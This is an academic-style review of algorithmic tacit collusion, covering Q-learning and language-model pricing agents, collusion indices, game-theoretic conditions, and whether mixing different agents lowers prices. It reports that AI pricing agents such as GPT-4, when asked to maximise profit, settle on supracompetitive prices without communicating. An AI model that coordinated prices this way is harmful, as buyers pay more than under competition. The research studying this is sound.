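# Does mixing different AI agents reduce tacit coordination, and what does it cost?

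## How pricing agents coordinate without talking, and how it is measured

Tacit coordination happens when several agents reach an outcome that is better for them than competition, without communicating or agreeing. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens in markets. For example, two petrol stations on the same road may keep their prices high for years without their owners ever speaking, because each owner expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting too. Competition law struggles with tacit collusion because a firm may legally consider its rivals' likely reactions when it sets its price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) traces how US courts came to look for proof of an agreement, usually some record of communication.

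Software now sets many prices, and pricing programs can reach the same outcome as the station owners. In simulated markets, programs that were not told to collude and could not exchange messages have settled on prices well above the competitive level. Almost all of this evidence comes from uniform groups, in which every seller runs the same program. Competing shops may well buy their pricing tools from different vendors, and it is not obvious that the result carries over to them. In the founding study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) suspected that programs of the same class coordinate more easily, but they left the question open and called for work on sellers that differ.

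### A market with known benchmarks

The usual test bed is a repeated pricing game. In each round all sellers post a price at the same moment, buyers respond, every seller collects its profit and sees what the others charged, and the next round begins. Buyers follow what economists call logit demand. The share of buyers who choose seller i is

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [ Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ) ]

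Here a is the quality of the product, p_i is seller i's price, and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing. Each option gets a weight that grows with quality minus price, and its share of buyers is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. μ measures differentiation, or how distinct the products seem to buyers. When μ is small, a slightly lower price wins most of the market. A seller with unit cost c earns (p_i − c) × q_i per round.

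Calvano and colleagues built this market for two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extends it to four, keeping quality at 2, cost at 1, differentiation at 0.25 and the appeal of buying nothing at 0. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and each seller earns 0.0815. At that price, no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05, and each earns 0.2011. Any price above the Nash price counts as supracompetitive, regardless of what caused it.

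A seller can earn more by undercutting the monopoly price while its rivals keep charging it. If three of four sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. With only two sellers, the competitive and monopoly benchmarks are about 1.47 and 1.92, so raw prices from two-seller and four-seller markets are not comparable.

The collusion index puts both versions on one scale:

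collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

On the profit index, 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. Because the index is calculated from profit, it is misleading when prices rise above the fully collusive level. A price index, calculated the same way from prices, can be used to detect this error. The table gives both indices for the four-seller market when all four sellers charge the same price.

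| Price all four sellers charge | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (Nash) | 2% | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 5% | 0.143 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 24% | 0.2011 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

At a price of 3.00, nearly all buyers have left the market. The sellers earn less than they would under competition, so the collusion index is about −0.40. An analyst who looked only at profit would conclude that the market is fiercely competitive, although the remaining buyers pay almost a full unit more than a cartel would charge.

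This has happened in practice. Lee ran 20 markets in which all four sellers used the same small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In four of them, the price stayed at 3.00, where every seller had happened to open. Those four runs lower the group's mean index to 0.72, while the median is 0.87.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates and corrects them from experience. Each cell of the table holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. In their two-seller market the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After every round the program rewrites one cell:

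new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, ·) ]

The situation is s, the price just charged is a, and the resulting profit is π. The round leads to a new situation s′, and max Q(s′, ·) is the table's highest estimate for any price in that situation. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, is the weight the program gives to future profits, so it measures patience. The learning rate α, here 0.15, is the weight the program gives to its newest experience.

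Suppose a cell holds 4.46, roughly the value of earning the two-seller Nash profit forever. The seller charges that cell's price, earns 0.34, and reaches a situation where the highest estimate is 5.00. The bracket comes to 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 5.09, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 4.46 + 0.15 × 5.09, or about 4.55. Every other cell stays the same, so if the program has stopped trying a price, its estimate for that price can stay wrong indefinitely. A variant called counterfactual updating addresses this by also updating the values of actions the program did not take.

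Two further settings determine what the program can learn. One is the exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random. Calvano and colleagues let it decay as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds and β was 4 millionths in their main experiment, so about two moves in three are still random after 100,000 rounds and fewer than 2 percent after a million. The other is initialization, the numbers in the table at the start. Their default was the profit each price would bring against a rival choosing at random. If the starting values are very high instead, each price the program tries earns less than its estimate, so the estimate drops and the program moves on to the next price, exploring without any random moves.

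Each experiment ran 1,000 sessions, and a session stopped once no seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. With two sellers, the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Cutting the discount factor to 0.35 lowered the index to 0.16, and sellers without memory priced close to the competitive level. We would expect both results if collusion depended on patience and memory. The main weakness is that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is too many for a shop to run at live prices.

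### Sellers that run on a language model

A language model is already trained, so it avoids that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same two-seller market. Each round, the program sends the model a text with four parts: a prompt to maximise the user's long-run profit; the unit cost and a ceiling on what buyers would pay; a table of the last 100 rounds, showing both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profit; and the model's notes from the previous round, headed plans and insights. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price.

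The model keeps nothing between calls, so the notes are its only memory beyond the table. A GPT-4 seller with no rival settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them. The text contains no reference to collusion or retaliation, and it omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a program.

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt and ran each 21 times for 300 rounds, with both sellers using the same version. One included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions, and with the profit version the sellers earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. In February 2026 they repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79, against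 a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and average profits gave a collusion index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 coordinated less fully than GPT-4 had, but it was still far from competing.

### When is a high price coordination?

Economists and computer scientists disagree about what these results show, partly because they define collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, for whom collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. Others define it by the harm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) counts persistent supracompetitive outcomes as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce them without anyone having designed them to. Fish and colleagues use the same broad sense. Buyers lose the same amount whether or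 not such a scheme keeps prices high, but it is still worth asking whether one does, because the cause of a high price helps determine whether a different kind of seller would bring it down.

The main alternative to punishment as an explanation for high prices is that sellers fail to learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, showed this with sellers that had no memory and so could not retaliate. The sellers still converged on prices well above cost when their starting values were very high, but they converged on the lowest price above cost when their starting values were neutral and they explored at random. The paper calls the high prices spurious collusion, because the sellers keep prices up only because they haven't learned that they could earn more by undercutting.

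Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that sellers can fail to learn that a price cut pays, even when every entry in their tables starts at zero. Their proof follows one path of play, on which every seller charges the high price in each round of the exploration phase. No seller tries a cut, so no table records that it pays, and the sellers keep charging the high price after exploration ends. They give an explicit lower bound, above zero, for the probability of this path. By the same argument, sellers can also get stuck at the competitive price, so chance during exploration can determine the outcome. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe another way coordination can arise without threats, in which the learners' errors become linked.

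To test whether high prices are sustained by punishment or result from a failure to learn to compete, researchers force one agent to cut its price and observe the response. Calvano and colleagues waited until two Q-learners had settled, made one undercut the other for a single round, and then let both return to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both were usually back to their earlier prices after about five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money overall for the seller that made it. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

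Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs and got the same result. When they forced a price rise instead, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same resting prices or cycle, so the pair would return there after any disturbance. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported much the same for 92 percent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the sellers restart cooperation.

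The most damaging result is that the agents' threats are weak, because they deter only one crude kind of cheating. The one-round price cut in the standard test was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan of deviation against each fixed rival, it gained 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 percent, though that figure counts losses one step at a time.

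Both camps accept that a response to price rises does not by itself rule out a punishment scheme, since even the textbook strategy of permanent retaliation reacts to any departure from the agreed price. Still, the forced-cut test now looks much weaker than it did in 2020. It also needs a baseline. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) applied a one-round deviation test during training and found about 41 percent of deviations unprofitable after 10,000 steps, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Unprofitable cuts are therefore poor evidence of collusion unless they are much more common than they would be among near-competitive sellers.

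Language models allow a different kind of evidence because researchers can read and edit their notes. Fish and colleagues restarted their runs from an early round, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot by itself explain the change. This is decent evidence that text about price wars helps keep prices up.

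Their evidence of retaliation is weaker. Under the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, and under the other prompt by a cut of about a fifth of a cent. Ordinary price-following would produce the same pattern. Dorner points out that a price cut is evidence of punishment only if the punisher gives up profit by making it, because a selfish competitor would also match a rival's lower price.

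### Mixed groups and the right comparison

Two sellers can differ in any part of the setup described so far. Q-learners can have different learning rates, exploration rates, starting tables, discount factors or memory lengths. One seller may know more than the other about demand or its rival's prices. They may also update at different times, so that one revises its price while the other's stays fixed. They may have different costs or run entirely different algorithms. Language-model sellers can differ in their prompt, in how much history they see, and in model family, meaning the developer, data and methods behind the model.

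These differences may affect prices in different ways, depending on which of the disputed causes keeps prices high. If the cause is threats, a newcomer that does not respond to them could bring prices down. If no seller has discovered that undercutting is profitable, adding one that explores more might be enough to lower prices. If some models tend to price high, mixing them with others may only average their tendencies.

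Comparing a mixed group only with a group of its more collusive sellers doesn't separate these possibilities. Suppose four sellers of kind A reach a collusion index of 0.80, four of kind B reach 0.20, and a group with two of each reaches 0.50. Replacing two A sellers with two B sellers makes the group more varied, but it also makes the average member less collusive. The second change accounts for the whole 0.30 drop from the A group's index, because 0.50 is midway between 0.80 and 0.20. Using only B sellers would have lowered prices further.

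The mixing effect avoids this confusion. Lee measures it as the mixed group's outcome minus the average outcome of the uniform groups of its members. In the example, the average is 0.50 and the mixing effect is zero. If the mixed group had scored 0.60, it would still be below the A group, but the mixing effect would be +0.10, and mixing would have left buyers worse off. The average must be weighted by the number of sellers of each type, so for three A sellers and one B seller it is 0.65.

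The mixing effect can mislead in two ways. First, if the market follows its lowest-priced member, the group of two A and two B sellers would score near 0.20, for a mixing effect of −0.30. That effect would come entirely from B's low prices, not from unlike sellers failing to interpret each other's behavior. Second, the baseline can be distorted by a model whose uniform groups drift far above the monopoly price. Such a model has a low or negative collusion index, which lowers the average and makes any mixed group that includes it look more collusive by comparison. A mixing effect computed from profits alone can therefore have the wrong sign as a measure of harm to buyers, so the price index should be reported with it here too.

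## What game theory predicts when sellers differ

One possible cause of high prices is the threat of a price war, and economists can calculate how patient a seller must be for that threat to keep it from undercutting its rivals.

### How patient each seller must be

Suppose every seller charges the same high price, and all of them will drop to the Nash price forever as soon as anyone undercuts. Economists call this plan a grim trigger. A seller that goes along earns the collusive profit π_c in every round. A seller that undercuts earns a larger deviation profit π_d for one round and the Nash profit π_N in every round after that. To a seller with discount factor δ, a profit of π in every round is worth π/(1 − δ), so going along pays if

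π_c/(1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δ × π_N/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_N)

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, apply this condition to two sellers with different discount factors. They then allow for imperfect monitoring, in which the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ. After an unnoticed cut, both sellers carry on at the high price as if nothing had happened. The price war becomes less likely while the gain from cheating stays the same, so the seller has to be more patient:

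δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / [ (π_d − π_c) + ρ × (π_c − π_N) ]

For a seller that cuts from the monopoly price to 1.50 in the four-seller market, the threshold is (0.342 − 0.201)/(0.342 − 0.0815), or 0.54. If its rivals notice only half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 0.70.

| Price after the cut | Profit in that round | Lowest δ if rivals always notice | Lowest δ if they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
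| 1.33 (Nash) | 0.268 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 1.50 | 0.342 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 1.60 (most profitable cut) | 0.355 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Keppo and colleagues allow a seller to cut its price only to the Nash price. This simplifies the algebra, but in the four-seller market it would badly understate the gain from undercutting, because a cut to 1.60 earns much more than a cut to the Nash price.

Even the highest of these thresholds is well below 0.95, the discount factor that Calvano and colleagues gave their Q-learners. A seller that patient would keep to the monopoly price even if its rivals noticed only 7 percent of price cuts. This theory therefore predicts an effect only when sellers differ greatly in patience or information.

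### The weakest member decides

Each seller has to meet the condition separately, and the condition doesn't depend on how similar the sellers are. A seller with a discount factor of 0.60 and another with 0.95 can hold the monopoly price together if they notice every price cut, but four identical sellers with a discount factor of 0.50 cannot.

An impatient seller does not necessarily force the price down to the competitive level, because sellers have less to gain from undercutting a lower collusive price. Keppo and colleagues prove this for their two-seller model, and it also holds in the four-seller market, where sustaining a price of 1.60 requires a discount factor of only 0.26. Suppose two sellers have a discount factor of 0.95 and two have 0.30. They cannot sustain a price of 2.05, but they can sustain 1.60, which gives a collusion index of about 0.51. Four sellers at 0.30 could also sustain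 1.60. If the mixed market and the all-impatient market both settle at that price, and four patient sellers reach an index of 1, the mixing effect is about −0.25. Buyers gain when two sellers are impatient, but they would gain just as much if all four were.

Information works a little differently, because a seller's temptation to cut its price depends on how well its rival can detect the cut. Poor data therefore makes a seller's well-informed rival more inclined to cheat, but not the seller itself. With two sellers, the one with worse data limits coordination. Larger groups may be more robust. If three rivals each notice half of all cuts independently, and any one of them can start the price war, they catch seven cuts in eight. The threshold for the most profitable cut then falls from 0.72 to about 0.60. Keppo and colleagues also assume that no seller ever mistakes an ordinary round for a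 cut. Programs that infer their rivals' prices from their own sales would make such mistakes, and some price wars would start by accident.

The rule that the least patient seller decides also assumes that sellers cannot trade market share for cooperation. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, sellers offer identical products, so a small price cut wins the whole market, and competition leaves no profit. A seller with discount factor δ then colludes if its share of the collusive market is at least 1 − δ. Shares must add up to one, so n sellers can collude whenever their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four sellers. Three sellers at 0.95 and one at 0.30 average 0.79, so they can collude if the impatient seller gets about 70 percent of sales.

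This qualification is real, but it is unclear how much it applies to pricing agents. In Obara and Zincenko's model, firms can communicate to divide the market. Agents that only post prices would have to reach such an arrangement by trial and error, perhaps with the patient sellers tolerating a rival that always charges a little less.

### Differences can assign roles

Tolerating a cheaper rival is central to price-leadership theory, in which some firms keep the price high and others benefit from it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms whose costs rise with output. Some form a cartel and set the price. The rest, called the fringe, take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable. The cartel has to restrict its output to keep the price up, so its members earn less than the fringe firms,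 though all firms earn more than they would under competition.

Cartel members may still choose to stay even though an outsider earns more. In the paper's example with four firms, each earns a profit of 0.125 under competition. If three of them form a cartel, each member earns 0.145 and the outsider earns 0.169. A member that left would earn only 0.142 because the price would fall, and the outsider would earn only 0.167 if it joined, so neither gains by switching. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite.

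Something similar is possible in the four-seller pricing market. If three sellers stay at 2.05 while the fourth charges 1.60, the fourth earns 0.355 and the others about 0.10 each, still more than the 0.08 they would earn under competition. The theory doesn't explain why the three keep their prices at 2.05, since each could gain by cutting its own price. D'Aspremont and colleagues assume that cartel members act jointly. Lee suggests that language models' dispositions might substitute for an agreement, so that a mixed market could be more collusive than a uniform market of either kind if some models tend to hold high prices and others tend to follow.

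Theorists disagree about who profits from price leadership. In Rotemberg and Saloner (1990), *Collusive Price Leadership*, firms differ in what they know about the market, and the leader earns more than the follower. A poorly informed firm may still prefer to follow, because the leader's price helps it judge conditions it cannot observe. Lee cites both this paper and d'Aspremont and colleagues for the prediction that the leader earns least, but only d'Aspremont and colleagues' older model supports it. Keppo and colleagues find that unequal data makes cheating harder to detect, but unequal data can also settle which firm should lead.

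Unequal patience may help sellers collude in the same way. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds that price leadership makes the conditions for collusion easier to meet when firms discount the future differently. By contrast, the firms in Harrington's (2011) *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* do not know who should lead or at what price. Although they all know a price rise will be matched, their price settles below the highest they could sustain.

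### A faster seller can raise prices without threats

All of these models require some seller to pass up a profitable price cut. Brown and MacKay's model, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), requires only that sellers differ in how quickly they change prices, which they had observed among large online retailers.

Their example has two sellers with no costs. Each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. In the second case, one seller can revise its price halfway through each period, while the other has to wait until the next period.

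Given the slow seller's current price p, the fast seller always charges its most profitable price, (1 + p)/2. If the slow seller raises its price by 10 cents, the fast seller raises its own by 5. The slow seller anticipates this and charges more, because it will lose fewer customers from a price rise than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed. When half of each period's sales come after the fast seller's revision, the slow seller charges 1.20 for a profit of 1.08, and the fast seller charges 1.10 for a profit of 1.21. If the fast seller responds instantly, the slow seller charges 1.50 for a profit of 1.125, and the fast seller charges 1.25 for a profit of 1.5625.

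Neither seller punishes the other. The fast seller ignores the past and acts in its own interest given the slow seller's current price. Two slow sellers would compete, and so would two fast ones, so the whole increase comes from their difference in speed. A cartel in this example would charge 1.50 and earn 1.50 per seller. Mixing therefore raises the collusion index by about 0.29 when the fast seller responds halfway through and by about 0.69 when it responds instantly.

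The sellers also have reason to stay different. In the halfway case, one of two slow sellers would give up as much as 21 percent of its profit to become fast, and one of two fast sellers would give up 8 percent to become slow. The result requires that each seller's best price rises with its rival's, as it does in most models of competing products. It also changes if both sellers can commit to rules that respond automatically to each other's prices. Brown and MacKay show that even two equally fast sellers can then sustain prices above the competitive level.

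Commitment can also overturn the rule that the least patient seller determines whether collusion holds. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) let the fast seller commit for several periods to a pricing rule that makes cooperation the rival's most profitable choice. Prices rise even if the rival cares only about the present, and buyers can end up worse off than under full collusion. An impatient competitor is therefore much less reassuring than the grim-trigger model suggests.

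### A learner can meet a seller that never reacts

Brown and MacKay's fast seller responds to its rival, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can survive even if one seller ignores its rival completely.

In the simplest market, two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1 on a fine grid. The cheaper seller serves everyone, and equal prices split the market. Competition drives the price almost to zero, while a monopolist would charge 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the gap between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. A no-regret algorithm brings its average regret toward zero whatever its rival does.

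Let the other seller draw its price at random in every round, with all prices equally likely. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The learner faces the same odds in every round. If it charges p, it wins the market with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, and to avoid regret the learner has to charge close to that in nearly all rounds.
2. The random seller wins whenever it draws a price below 0.50. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round. The learner earns 0.25.
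3. Demand is fixed at 1, so the average price buyers pay equals the two profits added together, or 0.375. Under competition it would be close to zero.

A seller that chose its odds more carefully could do better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found odds that raise the average price to about 0.74, with the two sellers earning nearly equal amounts, in numerical calculations on grids of up to 200 prices. They also prove that the learner also profits when its rival does. A rival that earns an average profit of c must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by charging c/2 throughout, and because it has no regret, it earns about that much or more.

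This result counts against the view that high prices come either from threats or from sellers that have failed to learn. A seller that picks its prices with fixed odds cannot threaten anyone, because it does not react to what its rival does. Some learners belong to a stricter class, called no-swap-regret, which means they could not have gained by replacing every past use of one price with another. If the learner is in this class and its rival picks the best odds against it, neither could earn appreciably more by switching to any other algorithm.

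Two such learners would compete with each other, and so would two members of a common family of simpler no-regret methods. If both sellers drew prices at random, buyers would pay 0.33 on average. With the mixed pair they pay 0.375, which is more than with either pair of the same type, and the mixing effect is about +0.21.

The competitive result in this comparison is the less practical one. For the simpler methods, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantee competitive prices only after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k^(3k), where k is the number of available prices. With 20 prices, that is about 10^78 rounds. Real learners may reach competitive prices much sooner, but the theorem does not show that they will.

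### Similar sellers may find the same price

The threat condition also doesn't determine which price sellers will settle on. Patient sellers could sustain any price from just above the Nash price to the monopoly price. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people can often reach agreement without communicating by converging on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* applies this idea to bargaining.

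Lee applies this argument to pricing agents. To collude tacitly, sellers have to find a common price and predict how their rivals will respond to a price cut. Both should be easier when the rivals follow the same decision rule. Four copies of one language model, given nearly the same text, may all start from the same round number. This is the only argument here that difference itself makes collusion harder, even among sellers that are equally patient and well informed.

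Agreeing on a price is not always profitable, however, as with the Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00. Differences between sellers can also create a focal point. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, by Agranov, Kim and Yariv, reports laboratory experiments on repeated coordination games in which even small differences in patience significantly reduced coordination failures, because the less patient player took the higher payoff first. The focal-point argument is therefore weakest when sellers can see how they differ and can tell from that who should do what.

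### What each account predicts

| Account | Groups to mix | Predicted price in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a price war | Patient with impatient sellers, or well-informed with poorly informed ones | As low as in a uniform group of the weaker kind |
| Price leadership | Sellers that hold high prices with sellers that follow | Above the average of the uniform groups, with unequal profits |
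| Speed or commitment | Fast with slow sellers, or learners with sellers that never react | Above both uniform groups |
| Focal points | Different designs with equal patience, information and speed | Below both uniform groups |

The threat account and the focal-point account both predict a negative mixing effect, so finding one does not show which account is right. Comparing the mixed group's prices with those of the less collusive uniform group can help distinguish them. If the prices match, a weak member is enough to explain the result. If the mixed group's prices are lower, the sellers are probably failing to coordinate because they are different.

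The accounts also predict different responses when an experimenter forces one seller to raise its price. Rivals using a grim trigger would cut their prices, while Brown and MacKay's fast seller would raise its own. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained usually cut their prices after a forced rise, so by this test they look more like sellers in a price war than fast followers.

Results are harder to interpret when a very patient seller is paired with one that cares only about the current round. The grim-trigger model predicts the Nash price, as it does for two impatient sellers. But if the impatient seller picks its best response to the last price it saw, the patient seller can lead its price upward, as Brown and MacKay's slow seller does with a fast one. The price would then settle above the Nash level without any threat of punishment. An experimenter who saw only that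 it was lower than the price between two patient sellers could easily mistake this for a weakened cartel.

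## Simulations in which learning rates, exploration or timing differ

Most of the theories in the last section assume that sellers know what a price cut would earn. Learning programs have to find out by trying prices, and two of them can make the same mistake at the same time. Such shared mistakes can keep prices high without any threat of punishment, so differences between the programs that keep their mistakes from coinciding should lower prices.

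### How learners fall into step

Banchio and Mantegazza call this effect spontaneous coupling. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* gives a simple example in which two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.50 or 2.00. Buyers purchase 3 − p units in total, where p is the lower price. They buy only from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2.00, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing, so the low price is the better choice whatever the rival does.

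Suppose each learner has no memory of past prices and ignores future profits, so that its estimate for each price simply tracks what that price has recently earned. It charges the price with the higher estimate, apart from occasional random moves. Play then goes through a cycle:

1. Both sellers charge 2.00, and their estimates for that price are close to 1. Their rare experiments with 0.50 earn 1.25, so their low-price estimates rise.
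2. One seller's low-price estimate overtakes its high-price estimate, and it starts to undercut. Its rival now earns nothing at 2.00 and soon switches to 0.50 as well.
3. Both sellers earn 0.625, and their low-price estimates fall. They rarely try 2.00, so their estimates for it hardly move.
4. The low-price estimates drop below the high-price ones, and both sellers return to 2.00 at nearly the same time.

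The mistake is in the third step. A price of 2.00 would earn nothing against a rival that charges 0.50, but the seller's estimate of what it would earn is still high. The seller learned that estimate almost entirely while its rival was also charging 2.00, and it doesn't try the price often enough to correct it.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyze the cycle by treating learning as a continuous flow of tiny updates. The estimate for a price p then changes at the rate

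α × (chance of charging p) × [ π(p) + δ × max Q − Q(p) ]

where π(p) is the average profit from p given what the rival is currently doing. The relative learning rate of a price is its share of all the updating. With two prices and an exploration rate of 10 percent, the favored price gets 95 percent of the updates and the other gets 5 percent, so the seller learns about its favored price 19 times as fast.

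This imbalance is between a single seller's prices and is separate from any difference in learning rate between sellers. If one seller has a learning rate of 0.05 and the other 0.15, both still learn 19 times faster about the price they favor. The difference might put them out of sync, but it doesn't remove the cause of the error.

More exploration does reduce the imbalance. To find out how much is enough, Banchio and Mantegazza use an investment game with the same structure as the pricing example. Two players each decide whether to put two dollars into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more, but both players do better if both invest. Learners that start with the same estimates can couple only if their shared exploration rate is below

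1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 the limit is 0.67, and for g = 1.2 it is 0.18. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set exploration at 0.10 or less. At that rate, with g = 1.8, the formulas imply that a coupled pair favors investing about 99 percent of the time. Below the limit, a pair can also settle on never investing, depending on its starting estimates. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a similar result for pricing, where Q-learners that explore enough do not collude.

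The coupling seems to survive unequal starting estimates. These make the path chaotic, so a tiny change at the start leads to completely different play later. But in the path Banchio and Mantegazza plotted, the learners spent over 90 percent of the time where each one's two estimates were almost equal, which is where the cycle takes place.

Two learners can also couple when they have different goals and make different choices, at least if they run the same algorithm. In a simulated advertising auction, each of two advertisers got the most clicks from the keyword for its own brand. Bidding on every keyword was the better strategy for each advertiser whatever the other did, but in 18 of 50 runs both learned not to bid on the other's brand. This raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

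### Updating the prices a seller did not charge

Some researchers use "synchronous" to mean that a single learner updates its estimates for all its prices at once (counterfactual updating), which tends to lower prices. Others use it to mean that rival sellers revise their prices at the same moment, which tends to raise prices.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested counterfactual updating in simulations of two sellers with identical products, a unit cost of 2 and a choice of 100 prices up to 10. Banchio and Mantegazza report that prices were supracompetitive when each Q-learner updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, but competitive when it also updated its estimates for all other prices, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. They prove that learners that update every estimate this way can settle only on 2.03 or 2.13 in this market, the two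 lowest prices above cost.

In the two-price example, once both sellers charge 0.50, a seller that updates both estimates lowers its estimate for 2.00 toward zero, because it would earn nothing at that price against a rival charging 0.50. Its estimate for 0.50 stops falling at 0.625, so it never has a reason to return to 2.00.

In games where one action is always best, the proof applies to each learner separately. A seller that learns about all its actions equally fast will find the best one even if its rivals use other algorithms or settings, as long as they keep trying every action. In the two-price market, one such seller should be enough to end the coupling. It settles on 0.50, and an ordinary Q-learner facing a rival that behaves consistently learns the best reply, also 0.50. The mixed pair would then be as competitive as two counterfactual updaters, and the mixing effect would be negative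 only because one member always competes. In markets where the best price depends on the rival's, the proof requires every seller to learn this way.

Counterfactual updating requires the seller to know how buyers would have responded to prices it didn't charge, though partial knowledge also helps. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, notes that Asker and colleagues substantially reduced collusion by building in only the fact that demand falls as price rises. A marketplace could also supply the missing information. After each display-advertising auction, Google tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won, which is enough to work out what any other bid would have earned.

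### Updating at the same moment

The last step of the coupling cycle depends on timing, because a seller that returns to the high price alone earns little and soon abandons it. Simulations usually have both sellers change prices at the same time, but shops that use different software have no obvious reason to do so.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested how much it matters whether sellers change their prices at the same time. They put two Q-learners in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used and gave each a random clock that determines when it revises its price. Whenever one seller revises, the other also revises with probability q. At q = 0 the clocks are independent, and at q = 1 the sellers share a single clock. The introduction describes the independent clocks as having different rates, but in the model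 both run at the same average rate. The study therefore doesn't pair a fast seller with a slow one, which is the difference that raises prices in Brown and MacKay's model.

The authors repeated the test with three kinds of seller, which differ in what they can see when they set a price.

| What each seller sees | Independent clocks | One shared clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About competitive | Collusive if exploration is low |
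| Its own last price and the rival's average price since then | Profits barely above those of random pricing, almost no punishment | Collusive, with punishment |
| Its own last price and the rival's current price | Still highly collusive, with punishment | Collusive, with punishment |

For sellers that see nothing, the authors ran 100 simulations at each combination of q and exploration rate, with 20 possible prices. They counted any collusion index below 0.043 as competitive, because one of the Nash outcomes on their price grid has that index. Sellers with independent clocks had an index about as low as that of competitive sellers. The index rose again at very high exploration rates, but only because the sellers picked high prices at random more often.

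In one run, two sellers with two possible prices updated together for 100,000 rounds and then switched to independent clocks. Before the switch, they alternated between high and low prices as in the coupling cycle. Afterward, their estimates fell steadily, and they ended up charging the low price most of the time. This is good evidence that coupling requires simultaneous updates, because nothing else about the sellers changed.

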